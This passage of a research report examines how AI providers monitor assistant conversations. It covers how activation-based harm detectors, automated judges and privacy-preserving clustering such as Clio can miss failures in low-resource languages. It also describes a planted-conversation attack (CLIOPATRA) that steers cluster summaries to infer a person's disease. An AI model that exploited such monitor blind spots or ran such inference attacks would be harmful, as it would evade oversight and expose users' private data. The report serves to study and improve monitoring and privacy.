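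Another option is to translate each conversation into English and classify the translation. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues describes a 2025 study in which this worked better than multilingual classifiers for most low-resource languages, but it also cites evidence that some harms change meaning in translation. A translator that does not account for how speakers count the hours would reproduce the error in the hospital letter.

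### Automated judges and hallucination detectors

An automated judge has to understand the user's request and the reply, and needs enough knowledge of the subject to detect mistakes. Aziz and colleagues had people check 600 of their judge's decisions about refusals, and agreement was high (0.79 by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement). But an even split across the study's 23 languages would give only about 26 decisions per language, too few to show whether the judge was unreliable in one of them.

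Recognising a refusal is easier than recognising bad advice. For AfriGuard, Azime and colleagues trained refusal detectors that did 43.9% better on average than existing ones.

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) did not use automated judges for Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They considered them unreliable because model outputs in these languages are often garbled and ideas of harm differ between cultures. Instead, they calculated how likely each model was to begin its reply with a standard refusal, such as "Samahani" ("sorry") in Swahili. The average probability was about 1%. This method misses refusals that use unusual words or are in the wrong language.

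Human labels are also an imperfect standard. For PolyGuard, three people labeled each of 50 items per language as harmful or safe. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement between an automated judge and a native speaker is therefore the same kind that occurs between two people.

Judges also have to catch hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact. In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested hallucination detectors in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They asked four open models factual questions, such as what the capital of Irion County, Texas, is. The largest model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama, correctly answered Mertzon in English and German but named other places in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu.

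The most successful detectors used the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Datta and colleagues measured them with AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When they trained and tested a detector in the same language, its performance differed much less between languages than the model's accuracy did. On questions about capitals, the models' accuracy was 64% lower in Bengali than in English, while the detector's AUROC was 6% lower.

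Detectors trained only on English did much worse. On the same questions, a second type of detector fell from an average AUROC of 0.80 in English to about 0.56 in Bengali and 0.52 in Urdu, barely better than guessing. Training on all five languages together recovered most of the loss. But that training used about 2,000 questions with known answers per language, which would be hard to collect for a language with 60,000 speakers. Each question also had a single correct answer, unlike most conversations with an assistant.

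### Detectors that read a model's activations

Developers can also use a model's activations to detect harmful requests, which takes much less computation than having another model read every conversation. If a detector trained on English worked in every language, it would be especially useful for languages with little labeled data. Three research groups have reached different conclusions about whether it does.

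Aziz and colleagues averaged a model's activations for harmful prompts and for harmless ones in ten high-resource languages. They took the difference between the two averages as a direction and scored each new prompt by how far its activations lay along it. These scores separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC above 0.85 in most of the 23 languages tested, including many where the model rarely refused.

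Harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages, though, so a threshold set in high-resource languages would miss many of them. One or two labeled examples of each kind in the new language were often enough to set a better threshold.

Oppong and colleagues used a direction derived from English alone and measured how much of its signal remained in four African languages. They calculated the gap between the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts along this direction, then divided the gap for each African language by the gap for English. Across three models, the result was below 10% in 11 of 12 model-language combinations. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%.

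A detector can still work when the gap between harmful and harmless prompts is small, provided that scores within each group vary little. Suppose the average scores of the two groups differ by 10 points in English and by 1 point in Twi. If Twi scores within each group typically vary by only a quarter of a point, the detector can still separate the groups with a new threshold. If they vary by 5 points, the groups overlap too much for any threshold to separate them.

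But in six of the 12 combinations, harmful prompts in literal translation scored slightly lower on average than harmless ones, so a new threshold would not help. This conflicts with the findings of Aziz and colleagues, who also tested Amharic and Swahili in Qwen and Llama models.

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, suggest that the choice of harmless prompts explains much of the apparent success. They trained detectors on English activations and tested them in nine other languages. In the easy version of the test, the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions that looked nothing like the harmful ones. Even a detector that knew only the length of each prompt scored 0.69. In the hard version, the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones, as a question about how to kill a computer process does, and length alone scored 0.53. These are some of the results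 for Qwen2.5-7B:

| Language | AUROC, easy test | AUROC, hard test |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

A second model, Aya Expanse, showed the same pattern. Poor translation does not seem to be the main cause, because Telugu and Vietnamese had translations of similar quality but AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.019 in Vietnamese. The drop may be partly because models split words in some languages into many more pieces. For Telugu, Qwen uses about eight pieces per English word. With only nine languages, the study could not separate the effect of this splitting from the effect of having little training data.

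The paper also describes its hard test inconsistently, at one point calling the 200 harmful prompts "safe requests". This is probably an error, since the numbers match the standard version of the test, XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones.

Training on English alone is unlikely to be the whole reason Oppong and colleagues found so little signal. Balani and Panda also trained only on English, and they still scored well in Amharic and Swahili when the test used easy harmless prompts. The choice of prompts may matter more.

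The hard test is more relevant to monitoring because real traffic includes many innocent questions about medicines, weapons in games and crime in the news. Even a detector with a high AUROC can be inadequate when harmful requests are rare. Balani and Panda cite a test in which the safety classifier ShieldGemma-9B had an AUROC of 0.939 but caught only 30% of harmful prompts when its threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless ones. On this evidence, a company should test a detector trained in English in each language, using harmless prompts that look suspicious, before relying on it.

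### How missed failures lower the reported rate

A company that counts only the failures its judge detects will report a rate that is too low wherever the judge misses some. If q is the true failure rate, s is the share of failures the judge catches and f is the share of good conversations it wrongly marks as failures, then:

reported rate = q × s + (1 − q) × f

Suppose the assistant fails in 2% of conversations in both English and a small language, and people check every flagged conversation, so there are no false alarms. If the judge catches 90% of failures in English and 40% in the small language, the company will report failure rates of 1.8% for English and 0.8% for the small language. The assistant will appear to work better in the small language because the judge misses more of its failures there. A larger sample would make these estimates more precise but would not correct this bias.

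Errors in language detection make this worse. In the earlier example, only 16% of the group's conversations are in the language, and the assistant fails in 10% of conversations in the language and 1% of others. If the judge catches 40% of failures in the language and 90% elsewhere, the measured failure rate is 1.4% for the group and 0.9% for the rest of the traffic, again ignoring false alarms. The group's measured rate is only about one and a half times that of the rest, although the assistant fails ten times as often in the language.

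False alarms, by contrast, inflate the measured rate of harmful use. If a classifier wrongly flags 60% of harmless conversations in a language, the raw figures will make its speakers look extremely dangerous. Staff might then raise the flagging threshold for that language, which would reduce false alarms but miss more real cases.

A company that knows both error rates can correct the estimate:

q = (reported rate − f) / (s − f)

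But it has to measure s in the language itself, which requires known failures. Estimating s to within about 10 percentage points takes roughly 90. At a failure rate of 2%, reviewers would have to read about 4,600 conversations in the language to find that many. An audit of 500 conversations would contain about ten failures. If the judge caught four of the ten, its true detection rate could be from about 12% to 74%. A reported failure rate of 0.8% would then be compatible with a true failure rate from about 1% to nearly 7%, even before allowing for sampling error in the reported rate.

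Speakers of the language can supply known failures more easily by writing conversations that contain deliberate mistakes. For example, they could translate 20 appointment letters, giving the wrong hour in each, and see how many of the errors the judge catches. If it catches none, the company can learn almost nothing from the judge reporting no such errors in real conversations.

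## How clustering and minimum group sizes hide small communities

Even if software identified every conversation's language correctly and an automated judge caught every failure, most people who study the results would still see groups of conversations, and a small community can disappear in the grouping. If software groups conversations by topic, those in a small language join clusters that larger languages dominate (dilution). If they form their own group, it may fall below the minimum size that the company sets to protect privacy, and the company withholds it (suppression).

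The examples below use the language with 0.02% of the traffic, which supplies about 200 conversations in a random sample of a million.

### Dilution in topic clusters

Clio groups summaries of conversations, and the summaries omit most signs of the language. Tamkin and colleagues told the model to write them in English, in no more than two sentences and without proper nouns. A summary of the conversation about the hospital letter might read "The user asked for a translation of a medical letter". It would read the same if the user had wanted Spanish, because a model following the rule on proper nouns would leave out the language's name. English summaries help Clio match similar requests made in different languages. But the clusters form around topics, so a small language is unlikely to get its own cluster unless its speakers ask about something that other users do not.

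A model names each cluster after reading 50 summaries chosen at random from it and 50 similar ones from outside it. The name has to reflect most of the summaries in the cluster. If the language makes up 0.02% of a cluster, the same as its share of the traffic, there is a 99% chance that none of the 50 summaries chosen from the cluster comes from a conversation in that language.

Speakers of small languages may use an assistant for translation more than other people do, which would raise their share of some clusters. Suppose that 60 of the 200 conversations fall into a cluster of 5,000 translation requests. They make up 1.2% of it, and there is still a 55% chance that the model reads none of them before it names the cluster. If the assistant fails in 10% of these 60 conversations and in 1% of the others, the cluster's failure rate is:

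(60 × 10% + 4,940 × 1%) / 5,000 = 1.11%

The cluster would contain 50 failures if the assistant served everyone equally well. The language's higher failure rate adds about five, and chance typically moves the count up or down by seven.

Clio puts each conversation in only one cluster, so a conversation about two subjects can also be missing from the cluster for one of them. Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. If the woman with the hospital letter had also asked for a week of recipes, Clio might have put her conversation under cooking.

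Analysts can partly reverse dilution. Clio records the language of each conversation separately, and an analyst can colour its map of clusters by the share of conversations in, say, Spanish. Tamkin and colleagues used this feature on about 2.3 million conversations to find clusters where Spanish, Chinese or Japanese was unusually common. They divided each language's share of a cluster by its share of the whole sample. For a small language, that ratio can be high by chance. If a language makes up 0.02% of the sample, a single conversation in a cluster of 100 is 50 times its normal share. Breaking clusters down by language also produces much smaller groups, which may fall below the minimum size.

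### Suppression of small groups

If the 200 conversations cover 20 topics, each topic has ten conversations on average. A minimum group size of 50, for example, would remove almost every topic, because a topic would need a quarter of the language's conversations to reach it.

Real usage is less even. Suppose 60 conversations concern translation, 36 schoolwork, 24 health, 16 official letters and 12 farming, while 15 other topics share the remaining 52. With a minimum of 50, the company reports only translation and withholds 140 of the 200 conversations. With a minimum of 15, it reports four topics and withholds 64 conversations, including all those about farming.

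Failures are hidden more easily than topics because they usually make up a small part of any group. Suppose a company reports the number of failures in each language but withholds any number below 15. In a language with 200 conversations, the assistant has to fail 7.5% of the time before the figure appears, compared with 0.0075% in a language with 200,000. A failure rate almost 1,000 times as high can therefore go unreported in the smaller language.

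Many rules also set a minimum number of accounts, so that one heavy user cannot make up a whole group. This undercounts people who share an account. If 40 pupils at a village school use one login, they count as one account, however many conversations they have.

Some small groups remain in the results under another label. Anthropic merges some clusters that are too small to publish separately and warns that the merged clusters can combine distinct activities. These conversations still count towards the totals, but a reader cannot tell what they were about.

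Communities that share a language are mainly at risk of dilution, because their requests resemble everyone else's. Patients with a rare disease may write in English, but their subject sets them apart, so clustering by topic could group their conversations together. If there are only 20 such conversations in a million, though, they will either form a cluster too small to publish or join a broad one about rare diseases. A congregation may have neither a language nor a topic of its own, in which case its conversations will be scattered across many clusters.

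### The minimums in Anthropic's published data

Tamkin and colleagues did not publish Clio's minimum numbers of accounts and conversations. They also withheld the number of clusters, because people who coordinate abuse could use it to work out how much activity would escape notice.

*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) analysed a million Claude.ai conversations from one week in August 2025. It excluded any cell, such as a country or a combination of country and task, with fewer than 15 conversations or fewer than five accounts. For clusters of similar requests, the minimums were 500 conversations and 250 accounts.

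The invented language's 200 conversations would pass the first test as a single group if they came from at least five accounts. If each conversation were equally likely to fall under any of 20 topics, the average would be ten per topic, and only one or two topics would reach 15 by chance. The conversations could not form a request cluster even if all 200 contained the same request. The second rule is also strict for communities with an unusual subject. Patients who supply 20 conversations in a million would reach 500 only in a sample of about 25 million.

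In several Economic Index charts and comparisons, Appel and colleagues included only countries with at least 200 conversations and US states with at least 100. They set these minimums because estimates from smaller samples are too uncertain, not to protect privacy. According to Anthropic's *Data Documentation* for the January 2026 release, Anthropic applies the same minimums, 200 for a country and 100 for a region within a country, when it combines the raw counts with outside data such as population. The raw file can therefore include some countries that the finished tables omit, which makes it a better starting point for researchers who want information about small places.

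Even so, the smallest places remain hard to see. The roughly 16 conversations expected from Australia's Northern Territory are barely above the privacy minimum of 15 and far below the regional minimum of 100. A breakdown by task could report a task only if nearly all 16 conversations concerned it.

Appel and colleagues put 25 countries and territories in a "Minimal" group because they had no recorded use of Claude, including Aruba, Tonga, Nauru, Samoa and Palau, each with its own language. A recorded zero does not mean that nobody there used Claude, because the privacy filter could have removed a country with, say, 12 conversations. Appel and colleagues also acknowledge that the random sample may have missed a little use in these places, and they suggest stratified sampling for future work.

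In the January release, the "not_classified" category contains both conversations that Anthropic filtered out for privacy and those that software could not classify. A large number in this category could mean that a country has many small groups, that the software could not classify many of its conversations, or both.

Before any minimum applied, Anthropic also excluded conversations from the August 2025 sample that its systems had flagged as possible violations. If its classifiers raised false alarms as often as the smaller HaloGuard does in Southeast Asian languages, only about 75 of 200 harmless conversations would remain, though Anthropic's classifiers may be far more accurate.

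Anthropic (2026) has since raised the Index's sampling rate, which should let more small groups reach the minimum sizes if those stay the same. However, it plans to raise the minimums in future studies with outside researchers.

### The auditor that removes identifiable groups

A cluster that meets the minimum size can still be removed for privacy reasons. In Clio's research runs, another model reads each cluster's name and description and rates them from 1 to 5 for privacy. A score of 2 means the text could identify a particular company, school or community. A score of 3 means it might narrow the possibilities to a few thousand people, which Tamkin and colleagues consider acceptable. They count facts about small groups, such as a village of 100 people or a business of 15, as private information, along with facts about individuals.

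Based on speaker numbers alone, a cluster about a language with 60,000 speakers should pass, and one about Warlpiri, which has a few thousand, would be borderline. But the auditor's instructions also list locations and proper nouns among the reasons for the lowest score, so it might remove a cluster that names either language. The examples in the instructions do not make clear whether it would. One mentions a job application to a restaurant in a named town and scores 2, while another names two presidential candidates and scores 5.

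Details about small communities may rarely reach the auditor. When Tamkin and colleagues tested the process on 5,000 conversations, nearly all the cluster descriptions scored 5, a few scored 4 and none scored 3 or lower. The earlier steps had apparently removed anything that pointed to a group of a few thousand people. This is good for privacy, but an analyst could not have learned from these descriptions that one village was getting bad advice. Tamkin and colleagues accept that their privacy measures may hide some important clusters.

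When Anthropic gave results to three outside research groups in 2026, its staff also manually checked every cluster from the open-ended questions and redacted or removed 1.8% to 3.3% of them, depending on the study. Some of the affected clusters described ways around Claude's safeguards, so the percentages do not measure how many small communities disappeared from the results.

### Languages inside country totals

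A country can meet every minimum group size while its figures hide most of its languages. Nigeria accounted for 0.7% of Claude.ai use in the August 2025 sample, or about 7,000 conversations. That total combines English, Hausa, Yoruba, Igbo, Nigerian Pidgin, Igala and hundreds of other languages. If one in 1,000 of these conversations were in Igala, there would be seven, but the country figures don't show the actual number.

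The *Data Documentation* lists many ways to divide the January data, including by country, region, task and whether Claude completed the task successfully, but language is not one of them. A reader can compare Claude's success rates in Nigeria and Brazil, but not in Hausa and English. The accompanying data on API traffic have no geographic breakdown, so they offer no indirect evidence about language.

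Grouping conversations by country also splits up people who share a language. Appel and colleagues assigned conversations to countries by IP address, so a Yoruba speaker in London counts towards the United Kingdom. A language whose speakers live in ten countries could have 100 conversations in the sample but fewer than 15 in each country. Publishing one worldwide figure for the language would avoid this problem without requiring any information about where speakers live.

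### Minimums with a mathematical guarantee

A fixed minimum does not fully protect privacy. If a group appears in the results only when it has at least 15 members, its appearance may reveal that a particular person was the fifteenth. Differential privacy is a formal limit on how much any one record can affect the results. Take two sets of conversations that are identical except that one contains an additional conversation. For every possible result, the limit requires:

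P(result with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

The same must hold with the two sets swapped. Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger privacy. If ε is 1, a single conversation can multiply the probability of a result by at most about 2.7, apart from the small allowance δ.

Deciding which groups to list under this limit is called partition selection. Suppose δ is one in a million, each user has one conversation, and each conversation belongs to one group. A group with no members has no chance of appearing in the list, and a group with one member has at most a one-in-a-million chance. A second member raises the maximum to 2.7 + 1, or about 3.7, in a million, and each further member multiplies it by roughly 2.7. With eight members, the chance is still at most 0.17%, and no method can exceed that without breaking the privacy guarantee.

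Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, use a method that adds random noise to each group's size and lists the group if the result is above a threshold:

threshold = (1/ε) × ln[(e^ε + 2δ − 1) / ((e^ε + 1) × δ)], rounded up

For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives 13.04, so the threshold is 14. The noise is a whole number between −14 and 14 and is usually close to zero. The chance that a group appears rises steeply near the threshold:

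| Users in the group | Chance that the group appears |
|---|---|
| 8 | 0.07% |
| 10 | 0.5% |
| 12 | 3.6% |
| 14 | 27% |
| 15 | 73% |
| 20 | 99.8% |
| 29 or more | 100% |

If the invented language's 200 conversations came from 200 users and covered 20 topics evenly, there would be a 91% chance that none of the 20 topic groups appeared. A single group for the whole language would always appear. Strong privacy therefore allows publishing a total for a language of this size, but not a detailed breakdown.

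The threshold rises if each conversation can belong to several groups, because removing one conversation then affects more of the results. With up to five groups per conversation and the same ε and δ, the threshold is 66.

### Topics lost in Urania

Urania is a research system from Google that produces summaries like Clio's with a guarantee of differential privacy. It places cluster centres using a private version of k-means, adds noise to each cluster's size and skips clusters whose noisy size is too small. A model then describes each remaining cluster using only keywords from a list prepared in advance. Three of the four methods for preparing that list use partition selection to remove keywords that too few conversations share. The guarantee protects individual conversations, so someone with many conversations gets weaker protection.

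Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chats. They measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. The table shows the results for different values of ε in the clustering step, though Liu and colleagues also tightened the privacy of the keyword counts from row to row.

| Privacy setting | ε for clustering | Share of topics kept |
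|---|---|---|
| No privacy guarantee | unlimited | 91% |
| Very low | 10 | 72% |
| Low | 8 | 46% |
| Medium | 4 | 27% |
| High | 2 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the very low setting to about 300 at the high one. The loss did not affect all topics equally. Between the first two private settings, the number of summaries fell by 11% but the share of topics kept fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the clustering method excludes certain kinds of conversation, but their test could not show which. They attribute much of the loss to how their private k-means places cluster centres, so better methods might keep more topics.

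In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a user asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, and it said yes. The non-private system put the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania put it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". Liu and colleagues explain that a specific word like "Russian" may be missing from the keyword list. When a model shortens the list to about 200 keywords, it is instructed to favour common and representative words, so the name of a much smaller language would have little chance of being kept.

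The first prompt in Urania also tells the model to ignore conversations that are not in English. One published example begins with greetings in Portuguese, so the model did not always follow this instruction. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how well private summaries could work for other languages. It also suggests that an automated check could miss the loss of detail. When a language model compared the two systems' summaries of the same conversation, it preferred Urania's 62% to 70% of the time.

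### What safety staff can see

According to Tamkin and colleagues in 2024, Anthropic skips both Clio's minimum group sizes and its auditor in safety investigations, because staff need to find and act against individual accounts that break the rules. The few staff with access could see a cluster of three conversations from one person, or any number of conversations in a less-used language. Suppression therefore limits what researchers and the public can learn, but Anthropic may still be able to see a group that is missing from the published data.

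The exemption does not prevent dilution, because a safety run uses the same kind of summaries and clusters. Staff can avoid much of the dilution by selecting conversations before they run Clio. Ahead of the 2024 US elections, they had a model judge whether each conversation concerned American politics or voting, and clustered only those that did. They could select conversations in one language the same way. The 200 conversations would no longer be mixed with a million others, although errors in language detection would bring in some that did not belong. None of the safety cases that Tamkin and colleagues describe was limited to a single language.

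A more serious restriction is that these runs look for spam networks, banned content and other misuse, so they are not designed to catch a wrong appointment time, which breaks no rule. Tamkin and colleagues do not explain whether staff may use the exemption to study how well Claude serves a small group. They do say that employees with an authorised business need can open examples from a cluster, so this is technically possible. The privacy rules that Anthropic published in August 2026 do not answer the question, because they cover data for outside researchers and exclude the company's internal use of the tool.

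| Who is looking | Minimum group size | Can they open conversations? | Can they break results down by language? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised safety staff (2024 rules) | None | Yes, if flagged | Yes |
| Anthropic staff doing research | Yes, figures not given | No | Yes, above the minimum |
| Outside research groups (2026 pilot) | Yes, figures not given | No | Only if their questions cover language |
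| Readers of the Economic Index | 15 conversations and 5 accounts per cell (September 2025) | No | No (January 2026 release) |

Similarly, OpenAI's cut-off of a million active users applies to one public chart of languages, and its staff may be able to examine much smaller groups.

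## Privacy risks to small groups and ways to monitor them safely

Minimum group sizes hide some failures, but removing them would put people at risk. Anthropic sets minimums for Clio because a rare topic might be specific to one person. The same reasoning applies to very small groups, because almost anything a report reveals about the group is also information about each member.

### How a summary can expose someone

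Suppose a report states that 15 people in a village of 300 asked an assistant about treatment for a sexually transmitted infection. The report names nobody, and 15 conversations from 15 accounts would meet the Economic Index's minimum for a cell. From the report alone, the chance that any given villager was among the 15 is 5%. But a neighbour who knows which 20 villagers use the assistant can infer a 75% chance for each of those 20. If all 20 had asked, the neighbour would know that each of them had, without tracing any conversations.

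Group privacy is the idea that information about a group can harm its members even if nobody can tell which member it came from. In August 2026, Anthropic published a threat model describing the harms and attackers it tries to guard against when it shares usage data. One of the harms is "small-group disclosure", such as learning something sensitive about the members of one recognisable congregation. Anthropic sets no fixed minimum group size because the danger depends on the subject. It considers a finding about 20 identifiable people who like swimming much less serious than one about 20 who want advice on ending a relationship.

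A single minimum therefore cannot suit every subject. Few speakers of a small language would mind if a company revealed that they often ask for help with appointment letters, but revealing that they often ask about a banned religion could endanger them all.

Readers can also work out some withheld numbers by subtraction. In Anthropic's example, a cluster has 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium, so the remaining conversation must show high frustration. Similarly, if a company published a country's total and the figures for all but one of its languages, anyone could calculate the missing figure.

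Releasing the conversations themselves would be even riskier. Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about people's views of AI. According to *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026), the script for one group of interviewees included the promise that "anything you share won't be personally attributed to you". Northeastern University reports that its professor Tianshi Li nevertheless identified some of the interviewees with an off-the-shelf language model. If a text were in a language with 60,000 speakers, the language alone would narrow such a search.

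### Attacks on published summaries

*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) tested whether summaries of conversation clusters reveal personal details. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted distinctive strings, such as invented email addresses, in most of them. Software grouped the conversations into 54 clusters and described each by quoting examples. Planted strings appeared in the descriptions of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. This was almost inevitable because the descriptions copied text from the conversations, whereas Clio's summaries paraphrase. The result is still a good reason never to publish quotations.

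Mehta then withheld clusters with fewer than 25 conversations and used software to remove email addresses, phone numbers and similar patterns. No planted strings appeared after that, but only 32 clusters remained. Mehta did not test the two defences separately, though the figures suggest that removing the patterns accounted for most of the improvement. All 32 remaining clusters contained planted strings. If both runs produced the same clusters, at least 30 of those 32 had exposed a string before, and the 25-conversation minimum alone would not have changed that. The minimum removed 41% of the clusters but only about 7% of the planted strings, so a researcher would lose many rare subjects but little of the total data.

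Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a deliberate attack on Clio in *CLIOPATRA*. They ran their own copy on public conversations mixed with artificial medical ones, so the experiment put no real patient at risk. The attacker knows a few facts about someone, such as their age, gender and a symptom, and wants to learn what disease they have. The attacker submits conversations designed to join that person's cluster and influence its description. These planted conversations also count towards the minimum group size.

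With 1,000 conversations in the pool and one known symptom, the attacker named the right disease for 39% of targets when the copy of Clio ran on Claude models, and for 81% when it ran on Qwen models. Guessing from the known facts alone was right 22% of the time. In a more cautious version, the attacker answered only when a description seemed to reveal the disease. The attacker then answered for 65% of targets on Qwen, with 98% of those answers right, and for 17% on Claude, with all of them right.

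The cautious attack worked less often in larger pools. When the attacker knew five symptoms, it succeeded on Claude for 26% of targets in a pool of 1,000 conversations, 8% in a pool of 10,000 and 2% in a pool of 100,000. Across all the models, Clio's automated privacy auditor flagged none of the 163 clusters that revealed a disease and gave more than half of them its best score.

These results suggest that two of the remedies for small samples could increase privacy risks. If a company analyses a small language separately to avoid dilution, the pool may shrink to a few hundred or a few thousand conversations, where the attack worked best. Reserving places for the language also makes each speaker more likely to be in the sample. In the earlier example with 500 reserved places, a small-language conversation was 49 times as likely to be selected as any other. Annamalai and colleagues tested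 neither situation, but descriptions of small-language clusters probably need stronger protection than those of other clusters.

The attack is harder in practice than in the experiment, where the pool always included the target's conversation. An attacker can't make a random sample more likely to include that conversation by submitting more of their own. A privacy consultant who blogs as Ted also notes that the experiment was done in laboratory conditions, and suggests that Clio may not need a mathematical privacy guarantee, partly because Anthropic was not sharing the data publicly. That argument applies better to internal monitoring than to the summaries Anthropic published in August 2026.

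### The 2026 research pilot and its privacy audit

Those summaries came from Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers. Anthropic (2026) worked with a Stanford group studying how people divide work with Claude, an Oxford group studying how people feel while using it, and METR, an AI evaluation non-profit estimating how much time coding agents save. None of the projects was about differences between languages. Anthropic could not stop the researchers from publishing unwelcome findings. The Stanford group found that more than half of conversations involved work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Errors in such conversations, or leaks of them, can do more harm.

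Anthropic gave the clusters to a team at Imperial College London, which had two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to identify users or otherwise break the threat model. The team failed to do either, but it did link one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description contained phrases distinctive of that software. Anthropic did not count this as a privacy violation, since many unrelated people use the project. Phrases from a community's own prayer book or health leaflet could point to a much smaller group in the same way.

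The audit is good evidence that readers of the published clusters will learn little about individual users. It is weak evidence about planted conversations, because its threat model covers only outsiders who work from what Anthropic publishes. Anthropic considers planting possible but impractical, because attackers would not know a study's dates or questions in advance and their conversations would have to survive random sampling and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that researchers in the programme, or people they know, could learn a study's design beforehand. They add that an earlier privacy test by Liu and colleagues was mostly ineffective against Clio, so a system that passes one privacy test may still fail another.

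Anthropic plans to raise its minimums "substantially" in future studies, so that a tool would need extremely wide use before a cluster could reveal it. The company has not announced the new numbers. The table applies some possible minimums to a sample of 250,000 conversations, about the size of each study in the pilot, and assumes that every conversation came from a different account.

| Minimum group size | Share of traffic a language needs to reach the minimum | Share it needs before a topic with a tenth of its conversations does |
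|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02% | 0.2% |
| 200 | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 500 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 4% |

The invented language with 0.02% of the traffic would supply about 50 conversations, so a minimum well above 50 would remove it. With a minimum of 1,000, a topic that makes up a tenth of a language's conversations would appear only if the language had at least 4% of the traffic. All of India had only 5.8% of Claude.ai use in late 2025.

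Clio is cheap enough to run that Anthropic could offset the loss by taking a larger sample. If Anthropic quadrupled both the sample and the minimum group size, about the same groups would remain visible, and each person would be hidden among four times as many others.

### How the US census lowered its minimums

Official statisticians have more experience with this problem. The U.S. Census Bureau's *What You Should Know About the Upcoming Detailed Demographic and Housing Characteristics* (2023) describes tables from the 2020 census that cover about 1,500 groups, such as Lebanese Americans and individual Native American tribes. For the 2010 census, the Bureau published counts only for groups of at least 100 people. For 2020, it removed the minimum for national and state counts and lowered it to 22 for detailed groups in counties and smaller areas.

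The Bureau could do this because it protected privacy by adding random noise to every count. Published county counts are within 11 of the true number 95% of the time. Haney, Berghel and colleagues (2024) explain in *SafeTab-P* that the remaining minimum has a different purpose, which is to prevent errors such as the noise making a county with no Samoan residents appear to have eight.

This minimum still leaves out some real groups. At that level of noise, a group of 11 people has about a 3% chance of appearing in a county's figures, a group of 22 about 54% and a group of 30 about 94%. If the group of 11 does appear, its published count will be at least 22, twice its true size. Small groups that appear in the tables therefore tend to look larger than they are.

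According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Data Quality for Detailed Race and Ethnicity Groups* (2023), the Bureau withheld 95.5% of the possible county totals for detailed racial and ethnic groups. Nearly all of these were for groups with no recorded members in the county. Advancing Justice-AAJC (2024), an Asian American civil rights organisation, called the lower population minimums an improvement on 2010 but warned that the method has limitations.

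Larger groups also get more detail. A group of 500 people in a county gets only a total, one of 1,500 gets four age bands for each sex, and one of 20,000 gets 23. An AI company could similarly publish a single failure rate for a small language and a breakdown by topic for a large one.

A developer that adds noise to its counts should publish the worldwide figure for a small language directly, because the noise builds up when readers add counts together. If each count has a margin of error of 3, the margin is about 7 for a sum of five counts and about 21 for a sum of 47.

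Noise can also treat groups more evenly than older methods. *Privacy and Bias Analysis of Disclosure Avoidance Systems* (Zhu, Fioretto and colleagues, 2023) used survey data from Massachusetts to compare noise with randomised versions of suppression and of k-anonymity, which merges categories until each contains at least k people. At one privacy setting, the total bias across all counts was 343 with noise, 1,003 with suppression and 3,297 with k-anonymity. The gap between the most and least biased counts was also smallest with noise. Suppression mainly distorts small counts, while noise affects every count and its errors largely average out.

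Noise can still make rates calculated from protected data misleading. Li, Coull and colleagues (2022), in *Impacts of Census Differential Privacy for Small-Area Disease Mapping*, studied deaths before age 65 in small areas of Massachusetts. They simulated deaths from the original 2010 census counts, then estimated death rates with three trial versions of the Census Bureau's protected data. The early versions often undercounted Black residents in places where few Black people lived, which made their death rates look too high. The estimated effect of being Black rather than white on mortality was 10% too large with the 2019 version, 6% with the 2020 version and 2% with the 2022 version, which had less noise.

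With real deaths, the overall pattern of inequality was almost the same in every version. Li and colleagues did not test smaller groups, such as Native Americans, for whom the errors could be larger. The failure rate for a small language could be wrong in the same way if the company added noise to both the number of conversations and the number of failures.

### Equal rules and unequal visibility

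Pujol and Machanavajjala (2021) argue in *Equity and Privacy* that privacy rules can protect every individual equally and still treat groups unequally. Such a rule has to hide any information that would identify a person. In a small enough group, membership alone identifies a person, so the rule has to hide the group. Their example is Holikachuk, an Alaska Native language with five known speakers. Nobody could publish much about its speakers without exposing them, whereas the same rule would barely limit what could be published about English speakers.

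Adding noise to data to protect privacy can affect public services. Pujol and other researchers used noisy data to simulate decisions about minority-language voting materials. Groups close to the legal threshold lost their materials much more often than groups far above it, which rarely lost them.

Pujol and Machanavajjala do not conclude that privacy and fairness are incompatible. People who know how much noise the data contain can allow for it. For school funding, they suggest adding a little money to the budget so that almost no district receives less than it would have without the noise. A monitoring team could investigate any language whose true failure rate might plausibly be high, even if the noisy figure is not conclusive. The team would then review more languages that have no problem, which would take the company time but do little harm to users if the reviewers protect their privacy.

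Lowering the minimum only for small groups would be harder to justify, because their members are easier to identify and so need more protection, not less. Collecting extra data about these groups has a similar drawback, because it puts them under closer surveillance than everyone else.

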